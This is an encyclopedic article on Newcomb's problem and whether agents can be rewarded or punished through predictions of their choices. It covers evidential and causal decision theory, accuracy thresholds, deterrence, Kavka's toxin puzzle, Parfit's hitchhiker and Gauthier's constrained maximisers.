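# Whether agents can be rewarded or punished through predictions of their choices

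## What it means to be paid or harmed for a predicted choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A person faces two boxes. One holds $1,000 in plain view, and the other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the closed one. Beforehand, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has predicted this one. It put the million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the person to take both. Nozick (1991) specifies in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* that the person knows all of this, and that the being knows the person knows.

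| | The being expected one box | The being expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Versions of Newcomb's problem differ in their details. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in the original, though a visible $1,000 is easier to explain and changes nothing. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*, includes a statement by Nozick which adds the rule that the being also leaves the closed box empty if it expects the person to choose by some random event, so the person can't get around the forecast by tossing a coin.

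The being in Newcomb's problem is a predictor, someone who forecasts an agent's choice and acts on that forecast. Compliance is the choice that the predictor rewards, or punishes the agent for not making. In Newcomb's problem, compliance means leaving the $1,000. To change the reward to a punishment, suppose the being instead removes $1,000,000 from the bank account of anyone it expects to take the $1,000. A person who takes the $1,000 will then probably lose $1,000,000, whereas in the original problem they would probably miss out on gaining it.

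With most incentives, the act causes the payment or penalty. A shop pays commission on what its staff have sold, and a court fines a driver for having parked on the pavement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying raises the probability of passing, which is a good reason to study. Taking one box, by contrast, has no effect on whether the million is there. It is only evidence of what the being predicted, and so of what is in the box.

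Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the timing of the prediction is incidental, as long as nothing the agent does now affects whether the million arrives. Making the prediction before the choice is one good way to ensure this, but a prediction made at the same time as the choice, or even after it, would work as well if the choice had no influence on it. The prediction also doesn't require anyone to hold a belief about the agent. A computer could run a process that tends to match the agent's choice, then send an electrical signal to a machine that places the money.

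### Evidence and effects

Decision theorists disagree about whether evidence of this kind should guide a choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. On both views the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adds up the results. The dispute is over which probability to use. In Nozick's notation, the evidentially expected utility of an act A is

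EEU(A) = prob(O₁/A) × u(O₁) + … + prob(Oₙ/A) × u(Oₙ),

where O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes, u(O) is what an outcome is worth to the agent, and prob(O/A) is the probability of O given that the agent does A. The causally expected utility, CEU(A), has the same form, but in place of prob(O/A) it uses a probability that reflects only the influence of A on O.

The two calculations agree for the student, because the link between studying and passing is causal, but they differ for the boxes. Suppose the being is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the person makes. An EDT agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from taking only the closed box, and $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 from taking both. A CDT agent starts from some probability p that the million is already in place and uses the same p for both acts, since neither can change what is in the box. The closed box is then worth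 $1,000,000 × p and the two together are worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

In a later family of theories, which includes functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as though it were determining the output of its own decision procedure. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, explains that these agents take one box because both the being's prediction and the agent's act depend on that output.

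### How good the prediction has to be

For an agent who does count the correlation between choice and forecast, how strong must the correlation be? Let c be the cost of complying and R the reward, and assume that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Let q₁ be the probability of the reward if the agent complies and q₀ its probability if the agent does not. Complying is worth q₁ × R − c, and refusing is worth q₀ × R. Complying therefore pays when

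(q₁ − q₀) × R > c.

The sensitivity of the reward to the choice is q₁ − q₀. For a punishment, sensitivity is instead the probability of the harm if the agent refuses minus its probability if the agent complies, and R is the size of the harm.

If the predictor is right with the same probability a about those who comply and those who refuse, then q₁ = a, q₀ = 1 − a, and sensitivity is 2a − 1. In Newcomb's problem c is $1,000 and R is $1,000,000, so sensitivity must exceed 0.001, which means accuracy must exceed 50.05%. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner's column arrived at that figure. Lewis gives an equivalent general condition, which requires the average of the predictor's reliability about those who take the $1,000 and its reliability about those who decline it to exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small sum to the large one.

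| Accuracy in both directions | Sensitivity | Reward needed | Most that an EDT agent would give up for $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | 0.001 | more than 1,000c | $1,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | more than 5c | $200,000 |
| 85% | 0.7 | more than about 1.43c | $700,000 |
| 90% | 0.8 | more than 1.25c | $800,000 |
| 99% | 0.98 | more than about 1.02c | $980,000 |

The puzzle therefore doesn't need the being to have a near-perfect record. A predictor who is right only 60% of the time can give an EDT agent a reason to forgo $100 if the reward is above $500. At 85%, the reward need only exceed about $143. The 90% row corresponds to a calculation by Schmidtz and Wright, who value taking one box at $900,000 and taking two at $101,000.

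An accuracy figure alone can mislead, however. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 people would comply anyway, and a predictor forecasts compliance for everyone. It is right 90% of the time, and 90% of those it predicts will comply do so. Its sensitivity is zero, because people who refuse are as sure of the reward as people who comply. As Schmidtz and Wright note, the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that the probability that a person complies given a forecast of compliance differs from the probability of that forecast given that the person complies. Only the second kind of probability belongs in the inequality, and the agent needs it for both choices.

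The 50.05% threshold assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same. If someone values each extra dollar less than the last, $1,000,000 is worth less than a thousand times as much to them as $1,000, and the threshold rises somewhat. If the reward is small relative to the cost, or the predictor is little better than chance, the inequality fails and both EDT and CDT agents take the $1,000.

### Agents who reject the calculation

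A CDT agent will not accept any of this as a reason to comply, because with the prediction held fixed, complying costs c and brings nothing, whether the predictor is 60% or 99% accurate. Lewis says he would take the thousand however reliable the process was. The dispute is only over which probabilities to use in the calculation. If the choice did influence the reward, as with an ordinary incentive, a CDT agent would use the same inequality, but with the difference in probability that the act causes instead of the difference it indicates.

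Nozick doubted that many people hold either view without reserve. Lower the visible sum to $1, he observed, and few will insist on taking both boxes; raise it to $900,000 and few will be comfortable leaving it. He cites no survey for this, but his explanation is worth having. He proposed that an agent give each kind of expected utility a weight, Wc for the causal and We for the evidential, and choose the act with the highest weighted total. If the weights sum to one, the condition for complying becomes We × sensitivity × R > c. With a being that is right 99% of the time, a weight of little more than a tenth of one per cent on the evidential side is enough to make an agent leave $1,000. To leave $900,000 takes a weight of about 92%. So someone who favours CDT but is not quite certain of it may still take one box at the standard stakes. (Nozick himself regarded the weights as measuring the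 legitimate force of each principle, and not merely doubt about which is correct.)

Doubt about the facts can have the same effect. Schmidtz and Wright hold that a person who knows the choice does not affect the closed box should take both boxes, but a person who cannot rule out some influence has reason to take only the closed one. At these stakes, a CDT agent would need to give that influence a probability of only about one in a thousand to take only the closed box.

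A CDT agent also has reason to act differently if it can act before the forecast. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it may meet, such as "leave the small sum whenever a good predictor has set up the boxes". A commitment binds an agent's later conduct even when breaking it would benefit the agent. Nozick gives an everyday example: others can count on a principled person to keep to his principles when tempted, though perhaps not under every temptation. If the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's policies or commitments, adopting the right one in advance causes the million to appear, so a CDT agent has reason to adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box when the time comes. Nozick imagined pills that turn a person into a consistent follower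 of one theory or the other. In a world with many Newcomb problems and large sums at stake, a CDT agent would take the EDT pill.

### What the scheme costs the predictor

So far the predictor has had unlimited funds and no stated purpose. A predictor who wants something benefits from the scheme only if the extra compliance is worth more than the resources spent on predicting and on giving rewards or carrying out threats.

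In an invented example, a predictor that is right about 85% of compliers and 85% of refusers deals with 1,000 agents, each of whom would lose $100 by complying. It offers $150, just over the threshold, to those it predicts will comply. Without the offer, 100 agents would have complied. With it, 600 do, and the other 400 follow CDT or doubt the predictor. The predictor pays 510 of the compliers and, by mistake, 60 of the refusers, for a total of $85,500. The offer produces 500 extra acts of compliance, so each must be worth more than $171 to the predictor to justify the payments, even before the cost of prediction. About a quarter of the money goes to people who would have complied for nothing or who did not comply.

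Now suppose the predictor instead threatens a $150 harm, which costs it $50 per person harmed, and people respond as they did to the reward. It harms 340 refusers and 90 compliers, for a total cost of $21,500, or $43 per extra act. As compliance spreads, the cost of rewards rises and the cost of threats falls. If all 1,000 people comply, the rewards cost $127,500, while the threats cost $7,500, all of it spent on harming compliers. Threats deserve as much attention as rewards partly because a threat that nearly always works costs little to maintain.

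Newcomb's being fails this test badly if it wants the $1,000, since it spends $1,000,000 to keep it. In the statement Gardner printed, Nozick suggests imagining the being as a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology. A research budget would explain the payments, but other predictors may not have one.

An agent also has to consider whether the predictor would follow through. Newcomb's predictor has already placed the money before the person chooses, so it can't save the expense later. When the reward or harm is due after the choice, delivering it can no longer affect whether the agent complies, so it is a pure loss to the predictor unless its reputation is at stake or a commitment binds it. An agent who sees this should lower its estimate of sensitivity. If the 85% predictor has only an even chance of following through, sensitivity drops from 0.7 to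 0.35, and the reward has to exceed about 2.86 times what the agent gives up by complying.

Whether the agent has a reason to respond, whether anyone can make the prediction, and whether the predictor would follow through are therefore separate questions. Newcomb's problem assumes that the predictor can make the prediction and will follow through, which is why philosophers could argue for decades about the agent's reasons without asking how the predictor does it or what it stands to gain. Outside the thought experiment, nobody can assume either. An EDT agent may be willing to respond to a good prediction and still ignore a stranger who claims to have made one, and a predictor who could read everyone correctly might have no use for their compliance.

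## Newcomb's problem and the reward that is already fixed, 1969 to 1981

Nozick heard about Newcomb's problem at a party in 1963 from Martin Kruskal, a Princeton scientist and friend of Newcomb's. He wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 paper, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the *Journal of Philosophy* called the excitement that followed "Newcombmania".

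### Nozick's two arguments

The two principles in Nozick's title usually lead to the same choice, but they conflict in Newcomb's problem. The first is to maximise expected utility as an EDT agent does, which favours taking only the closed box. The second is the dominance principle, which is to choose an act over another if it turns out better in every possible state of the world. This favours taking both boxes, which yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is in the closed box.

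In his 1974 statement for Gardner's column, Nozick supported the dominance argument with a variation in which the far side of the closed box is transparent and someone has been looking into it for a week. Whatever that person sees, taking both boxes would leave the chooser $1,000 better off than taking only the closed one. Nozick could find no significant difference between this case and the original.

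Whether one act dominates another depends on how one lists the states, which is a problem for the dominance principle. If the states are that the being's prediction is right and that it is wrong, neither act dominates. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 if the prediction is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, while taking one brings $1,000,000 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Many of Gardner's readers therefore wanted to apply the dominance principle only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and to use expected utility everywhere else. Nozick had considered the same restriction in 1969 and rejected it because of a case like this one.

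A man knows that his father is either S or T, but not which. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and any child of S will die of it too. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards the scholarly life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as a scholar whether or not he dies young. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father, so under the restricted principle he should play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since playing baseball does not change who his father is. He concluded that an agent may rely on dominance whenever the acts do not influence the states, even if the acts are evidence about the states, and he therefore favoured taking both boxes.

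Nozick recognized in two footnotes to his 1969 paper that the disease case is not an exact parallel to the boxes. In one, he concedes that preferring scholarship is probably as strong a sign of the gene as choosing it, so a man who knows what he prefers would learn little more from his choice about whether he has the gene. In the other, he mentions two ways the boxes differ. The being predicts the very act the person is considering, and the person's earlier state partly explains both the prediction and the act.

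Nozick offered little beyond that shared explanation of how the being works. In 1969 he wrote that it might come from another planet with an advanced science, and that the chooser knows it is friendly. As far as the chooser knows, it has never made a mistake, including about people much like the chooser. Nozick gave no accuracy figure and wrote only of "enormous confidence". By 1974 he had added that the being might measure people's brain states before making its predictions. He made an exception for an infallible being, where he thought one should take only the closed box. This is hard to reconcile with his own test, because the choice has no more influence on an infallible forecast than on one that is right 99.9% of the time.

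### Two kinds of expected utility

Nozick admitted that he had used the idea of influence without explaining it. An explanation came from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. Gibbard and Harper call a statement of the form "if I were to do A, then O would happen" a counterfactual, and the usual symbol for it is A □→ O. They write V for the evidentially expected utility that an EDT agent maximises. A CDT agent instead maximises U, which uses the probabilities of counterfactuals:

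U(A) = Σ prob(A □→ O) × u(O),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes.

Suppose a person is about to take both boxes and the closed box is empty. The being's record supports the statement "if I take only the closed box, I will be a millionaire". But U depends on the counterfactual "if I were to take only the closed box, I would get a million", which is false because the box is empty and leaving the $1,000 behind would not fill it.

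Critics have questioned whether counterfactuals work as Gibbard and Harper use them, with the past held fixed. On their reading, if the person did something else, the forecast would stay the same and would be wrong. *Two-boxing is irrational* notes that this must be so even if the being's predictions are in fact always correct. Ordinary English is less strict. We can truly say of someone who insists on eight hours' sleep that, if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual because it reasons from a supposed event back to what must have come before it. The paper allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their counterfactuals do not backtrack. But the stipulation doesn't show that a rational person should use them to choose, which one-boxers (people who would take only the closed box)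 deny. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that people drawn to this approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop defining CDT by counterfactuals.

Gibbard and Harper also described a predictor that harms people. Death keeps an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, that lists a city and a day for each person. Anyone who is in the listed city on that day dies. A man in Damascus learns that his day is tomorrow, and he can stay or flee to Aleppo. If he expects to stay, the book probably lists Damascus, and he would do better to leave. If he expects to leave, it probably lists Aleppo, and he would do better to stay. The option with the higher U therefore changes with what he expects to do. Death favours neither city, so its forecasts give him no incentive to choose either, however accurate they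 are. To change behaviour, a predictor has to spare the people it expects to comply.

### Why two-boxers end up poorer

People who take only the closed box nearly always become millionaires, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. One-boxers see this as evidence against CDT. Gibbard and Harper replied that if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who favours taking one box, illustrates the two-boxers' point with a superintelligence that pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. Acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false.

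Lewis also defended two-boxing in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that the closed box is already empty when two-boxers choose, so they never had a choice about whether to have a million. He preferred to say that the being "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the payment. The economist William Bamberger had made a related point in a letter to Gardner's column. He thought one-boxers were comparing the average winnings of two groups when they should compare the two payoffs open to one person.

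In a letter to Lewis, Stalnaker (1980) argued that a two-boxer has no reason to wish they had chosen differently. After taking both boxes, it is rational to bet that there is no million, while if they had taken only one, it would have been rational to bet that there is. But choosing differently would have changed only the fair odds, not the contents of the box.

Lewis did not expect this to convert anyone. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. His answer was that they can't. To show why, he imagined that the being changes its policy. It announces, convincingly, that it will now leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Let m₁ be the chooser's probability of a million given that they take one box, and m₂ the probability given that they take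 both. EDT favours one box if m₁ is greater than m₂ + 0.001, and both boxes if it is smaller. There are three cases:

- If EDT favours one box, the being pays the people it expects to take both. Then m₁ is near 0 and m₂ is near 1, so EDT favours both boxes after all.
- If EDT favours both boxes, the being pays the people it expects to take one. Then m₁ is near 1 and m₂ is near 0, so EDT favours one box after all.
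- If the two acts tie, neither is irrational and the being never pays. Then m₁ and m₂ are both near 0, and EDT favours both boxes for the sake of the visible $1,000.

The being cannot carry out the new policy, because every case is contradictory. A convincing promise to pay for a choice makes that choice rational by EDT's standard if the payment is large enough, so the being can enrich EDT-irrational people only by surprise. It can openly reward people who are irrational by CDT's standard, because CDT agents think it irrational to take one box whatever the being has promised to put in it. Lewis called the result a "standoff", since one-boxers can consistently say that the two-boxers' poverty proves something and two-boxers can consistently deny it.

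Someone objected to Lewis in discussion that an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) might reason, "I'll do the rational thing, so there will be no million for me, so I should take both boxes and get my $1,000." Lewis replied that an agent who is already certain of what they will do is no longer deliberating. If the agent gives taking one box a probability of zero, the probability of a million given that choice is undefined, so EDT cannot compare the two choices.

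The dispute since then has mostly been about the two-boxers' claim that they never had the opportunity to get a million. The philosopher Arif Ahmed attacks this defence in *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019). In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Without his knowledge, Black has been watching for any sign that he will decide otherwise, and would step in to prevent it. Black sees no sign and does nothing. Many philosophers conclude that Jones could not have done otherwise. Since nothing actually stood in his way, they must be allowing Black's behaviour to vary with what Jones was going to choose. Two-boxers instead hold the being's behaviour fixed, and with it the contents of the box, when they ask what the chooser could have got. Ahmed argues that they must therefore either accept that Jones had the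 opportunity to do otherwise or give up their defence. A two-boxer can accept that Jones had this opportunity, which is a problem only for those who found Frankfurt's conclusion about him convincing.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), defends two-boxers by distinguishing between doing well because of one's opportunities and because of one's decisions. Suppose a host offers blue-eyed guests a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and brown-eyed guests a choice between nothing and $1,000. A blue-eyed guest who takes the smaller sum will leave much richer than a brown-eyed guest who takes the larger one, but not because of better judgement. A one-boxer can object that eye colour has nothing to do with how people choose, whereas the being fills the box according to the choice it expects. Wells also constructs a new problem in which, he argues, EDT followers end up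 poorer than CDT followers who had the same opportunities. If he is right, EDT fails the one-boxers' own test, which judges a theory by how rich its followers become.

Ahmed denied this in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, his reply in the journal *Mind*. He found four possible decision problems in Wells's example and argued that EDT followers do at least as well as CDT followers in each.

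The opportunity defence also applies to punishment. In *Newcomb University*, a satire on CDT, a character called Causey chooses to receive a shock. CDT's defenders could reply that agents like Causey typically face only outcomes that involve a shock, so picking an ordinary shock over a worse one is no embarrassment. An EDT agent would point out that agents who choose differently typically don't face those outcomes.

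### A replica in place of the being

In his 1979 paper on the prisoners' dilemma, Lewis showed that Newcomb's problem can arise without an extraordinary predictor. Two people sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 or decline it. If one declines, the other receives $1,000,000. Each person faces the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the partner's choice in place of the predictor's forecast. Taking the $1,000 leaves a person $1,000 richer whatever the partner does, but if both take it, neither receives the $1,000,000.

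For Lewis, the partner can replace the being because any process that tends to match the choice is enough, provided the choice doesn't affect it. He thought the best example was simulation, in which someone makes a replica of the chooser, puts it in a replica of the situation, and sees whether it takes its $1,000. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate of the person, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and it could be a poor one. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position, such as the partner in the other room.

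Lewis's threshold for average reliability is 50.05% at these stakes, so even a poor replica can be good enough. Suppose I think that if I take the $1,000, there is a 60% chance that my partner does too, and that if I decline, there is a 45% chance that my partner does too. The average is 52.5%, which is above the threshold. By EDT's calculation, taking the money is worth $1,000 + 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $401,000, and declining is worth 0.45 × $1,000,000 = $450,000. Under EDT, I should therefore decline, even though my partner will probably take the money whatever I do.

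The threshold is low because one sum is so much larger than the other. If my partner's declining brought me $2,000 instead of $1,000,000, the small sum would be half the large one, and the average would have to exceed (1 + 0.5)/2, or 75%. Few strangers resemble each other that closely. Lewis accepted that when the partner falls below the threshold, both theories recommend taking the money. So prisoners' dilemmas could be "deplorably common in real life", as he writes, without EDT and CDT often disagreeing about them.

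The prisoners' dilemma also doesn't require anyone who wants to reward compliance. The partner only decides whether to take $1,000, and the million is paid according to the rules. A correlation between two choices can therefore give an EDT agent a reason to comply even if no one has predicted the agent's choice or wants to influence it.

Lewis would take the $1,000 even if his exact duplicate were in the next room. Others find this case the hardest for CDT. Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which each person has a double in the other half who does everything they do. A person can get a bird killed in the other half by throwing a stone in the right way in this one. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done. He complains that Lewis was not persuaded by his own points.

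Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about two copies of a deterministic AI system that receive identical inputs. He objects in particular to the values a CDT agent assigns to its options. If the agent is 99% sure that its copy will take the $1,000, it values declining at $10,000 and taking at $11,000. But the copies can't choose differently, so an agent that declines should expect $1,000,000. A CDT agent would answer that the $10,000 measures what declining would cause and isn't a forecast of what the agent will receive.

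### The great-grandfather's boxes

But another case, whose framing Carlsmith credits to the philosopher Amanda Askell, strengthens his inclination to take both boxes. The predictor is your great-grandfather, who is long dead and was right about 80% of the time. He left the two boxes in the attic of the family estate for you to open on your eighteenth birthday. When you go up to open them, you can see the $1,000 through the glass.

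EDT gives him little reason to feel this. At 80% accuracy, the closed box alone has an expected value of $800,000 and the two together $201,000, so leaving the $1,000 is still far better. Nozick's proposal to give some weight to each theory doesn't explain the shift either. To leave the $1,000, an agent must give evidential reasoning a weight of about 0.10% if the being is right 99% of the time, and about 0.17% if it is right 80% of the time. Hardly anyone could have a weight between those figures. For a CDT agent, the change of predictor makes no difference.

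Something else must therefore explain the intuition. When the predictor is a superintelligence that filled the boxes yesterday, people may suspect that it can still respond to their choice, and even a slight suspicion would justify leaving the $1,000. A man who died decades ago can't respond. People may also doubt that his 80% record applies to them, since he never met them. The case changes the predictor's power and accuracy together, so it can't show which matters more. Comparing a superintelligence that is right 80% of the time with a dead relative who was almost never wrong would separate the two. Carlsmith is also reporting only his own reaction, and he still concludes that taking one box is the right choice.

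### How people divide

Nozick wrote in 1969 that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly on what it was, and many on each side thought the other was being silly. Later counts found a less even split.

| Group | One box | Both boxes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 148 letters to Gardner's column | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 2009 | 21% | 31% | 47% |
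| PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 2020 | 31.2% | 39.0% | about 30% |

Among those who picked a side, about 40% of philosophers chose one box in 2009 and about 44% in 2020, compared with 71% of the letter-writers. The letter-writers were self-selected, so they may not represent the magazine's readers. The "other" answers in Gardner's mail came from people who wanted to cheat or thought the set-up was impossible.

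These figures don't measure how many people a real predictor could influence, because the million was imaginary and some people would take both boxes for reasons unrelated to CDT. Some of Gardner's correspondents would try to choose one box if the being had not yet made its prediction, and several of them hoped to switch to both at the last minute. Nozick thought they underestimated the being. The novelist Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes without hesitation, fully expecting to lose the million, because taking only one would show that he was willing to be a slave for the money.

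## Predictors with ordinary human insight, 1978 to 1994

A predictor can be an ordinary person. A lender judges whether a borrower will repay, a government judges whether a rival would fight back, and both have to act before they find out. Several philosophers worked on cases like these from the late 1970s onwards. Their predictors have everyday motives, such as getting paid for a rescue or avoiding a war, which are easier to explain than the motives of the being in Newcomb's problem.

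### Intending a retaliation

Deterrence works when a potential attacker holds back because it expects its victim to retaliate. The attacker is the predictor, retaliating is compliance, and the reward is peace. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) asked what the victim should do if retaliating would be wrong.

He described a nation that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation will stop a rival superpower from attacking. The nation expects the threat to work only if it is sincere, because the rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or spies. It also knows that retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. If the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to strike back.

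Kavka argued that it can be right for the nation to intend to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts the natural principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He thought the principle usually holds because an intention normally matters only through the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the occasion for the act never comes. His argument depends on the assumption that when enormous harm and injustice are at stake, an agent should do whatever has the highest expected utility, as long as the risk of doing something inherently evil is small.

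But a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a rational agent's intentions depend on what it thinks it has reason to do. It would first have to change its values, perhaps through re-education, until it was willing to retaliate. Kavka concluded that it could be right for a good agent to try to corrupt itself. He compared the corrupted self to a vengeful officer or automatic machine that a defender might put in control of the weapons.

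Lewis mentions in *Devil's Bargains* that there may be other reasons not to form the intention. It might be too risky or unlikely to succeed, or it might damage relations between the two parties. Kavka thought that few real situations fit his description, because bluffing is usually a promising option. If a predictor can't tell a bluff from a real intention, the agent has a reason to bluff but not to form the intention.

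### A million for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), an eccentric billionaire shows a person a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. He will pay the person $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the person intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which the person trusts completely, will check for the intention, so bluffing is impossible. The person doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and will know hours before the time for drinking whether the money has arrived.

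The person would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But by the afternoon, drinking will bring no benefit. Someone who sees this at midnight expects not to drink, and so doesn't intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight fails for the same reason. The contract rules out hypnosis and commitments such as hiring a hitman to kill the person if they don't drink. Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so we can't intend whatever we like, just as we can't believe whatever we like.

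The scanner detects a present intention, and what the person does the next day matters only if it correlates with that intention. In Kavka's story, the person remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that earlier winners had drunk. A private investigator reports that nobody has received the offer before or, in an alternative version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. In that version, the sensitivity of the prize to drinking is negative, so an EDT agent has no more reason to drink than a CDT agent. If winners had nearly always drunk and losers nearly always hadn't, the person would face Newcomb's problem with avoiding a day's illness in place of the $1,000.

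Kavka's scanner never makes a mistake, but Wapner (2024) considers a fallible lie detector. Wapner estimates that current detectors correctly identify 70% to 80% of both true and false statements, but warns that their accuracy is hard to determine. At those rates, someone who sincerely declares an intention to drink the toxin has a 70% to 80% chance of winning the million, and a liar has a 20% to 30% chance. Sincerity therefore raises expected winnings by $400,000 to $600,000. But a person who can't form the intention can still lie, with expected winnings of $200,000 to $300,000, and not drink the toxin.

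### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a driver who predicts a stranger's choice from his face and voice. The stranger's car has broken down in the desert at night. The driver, the only other person nearby, would take him home for a large reward, which he can't pay until he gets there. The stranger never does what would be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Once he is home, paying would only cost him money, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can see this and leaves him stranded.

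This case is now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. If the man values the rescue at $1,000,000 and the reward is $1,000, the stakes match those in Newcomb's problem, and he would benefit from becoming trustworthy beforehand even if the driver could read faces only slightly better than chance. But when the hitchhiker chooses whether to pay, he already knows that he has been rescued. Even an EDT agent would then refuse, because paying is no longer evidence about whether the driver will rescue him.

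Parfit argued that the man can't simply decide in the desert that he will pay, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. The man has to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him. Parfit agreed that self-interest gives the man a reason to make that change, but denied that this makes it rational, by the standard of self-interest, to pay on arrival.

Parfit defended this view with a case about threats. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, which he uses to force the other to work for him. The victim would benefit from becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, because threatening him would then be pointless. But suppose the bomb's owner forgets about this change and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. Parfit thought refusing would clearly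 be irrational, even though the disposition to refuse had been worth acquiring.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that an agent who is right to acquire a disposition of this kind is also right to act on it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two kinds of people who meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Straightforward maximisers always do what is best for themselves given what others do. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, and otherwise defect. Someone who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 2/3, and if both defect, each gets 1/3.

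Constrained maximisers would do well if everyone could read everyone else's disposition perfectly, but they would be exploited if nobody could. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, q the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet, and r the share of constrained maximisers in the population. In all other cases, both players defect and get 1/3.

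A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 over that baseline by cooperating with another of its kind, and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser exploits it. Its expected payoff is

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever it exploits someone, so it expects

1/3 + 2rq/3.

Constrained maximisation pays when its expected payoff is higher, which simplifies to

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

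If half the population is constrained, r is 0.5 and the ratio p/q must exceed 3. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, both dispositions yield exactly 0.4. If better detection lowers q to 0.1, constrained maximisers expect about 0.417 and straightforward ones about 0.367. The ratio must exceed about 2.1 when nine people in ten are constrained, but 11 when only one in ten is. A few cooperators among many defectors therefore need to be very good at recognising each other, because they seldom meet anyone who would reward them. A partner cooperates with a constrained maximiser with probability rp and with a straightforward one with probability rq, so the sensitivity, which is the difference between the two, shrinks as r falls.

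An obvious objection is that agents would do even better by only seeming cooperative. A straightforward maximiser who could pass for a constrained one would get a payoff of 1 from every constrained maximiser it met. Gauthier replied that translucent people can't rely on passing, and that constrained maximisers have to cultivate the ability to detect insincerity. If they lose out because they neglected this ability, he argued, their mistake was neglecting it rather than constraining themselves.

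This reply works only if people's ability to detect defectors stays ahead of defectors' ability to pretend, and defectors have every reason to get better at pretending. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes this as an evolutionary arms race, which could end in a standoff or with one ability ahead of the other. The economist Robert Frank was more hopeful. He proposed that emotions such as sympathy and gratitude move people to be generous and also produce outward signs that are hard to fake. But Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) point out in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* that a mutation that let defectors give the same signs just as easily would spread.

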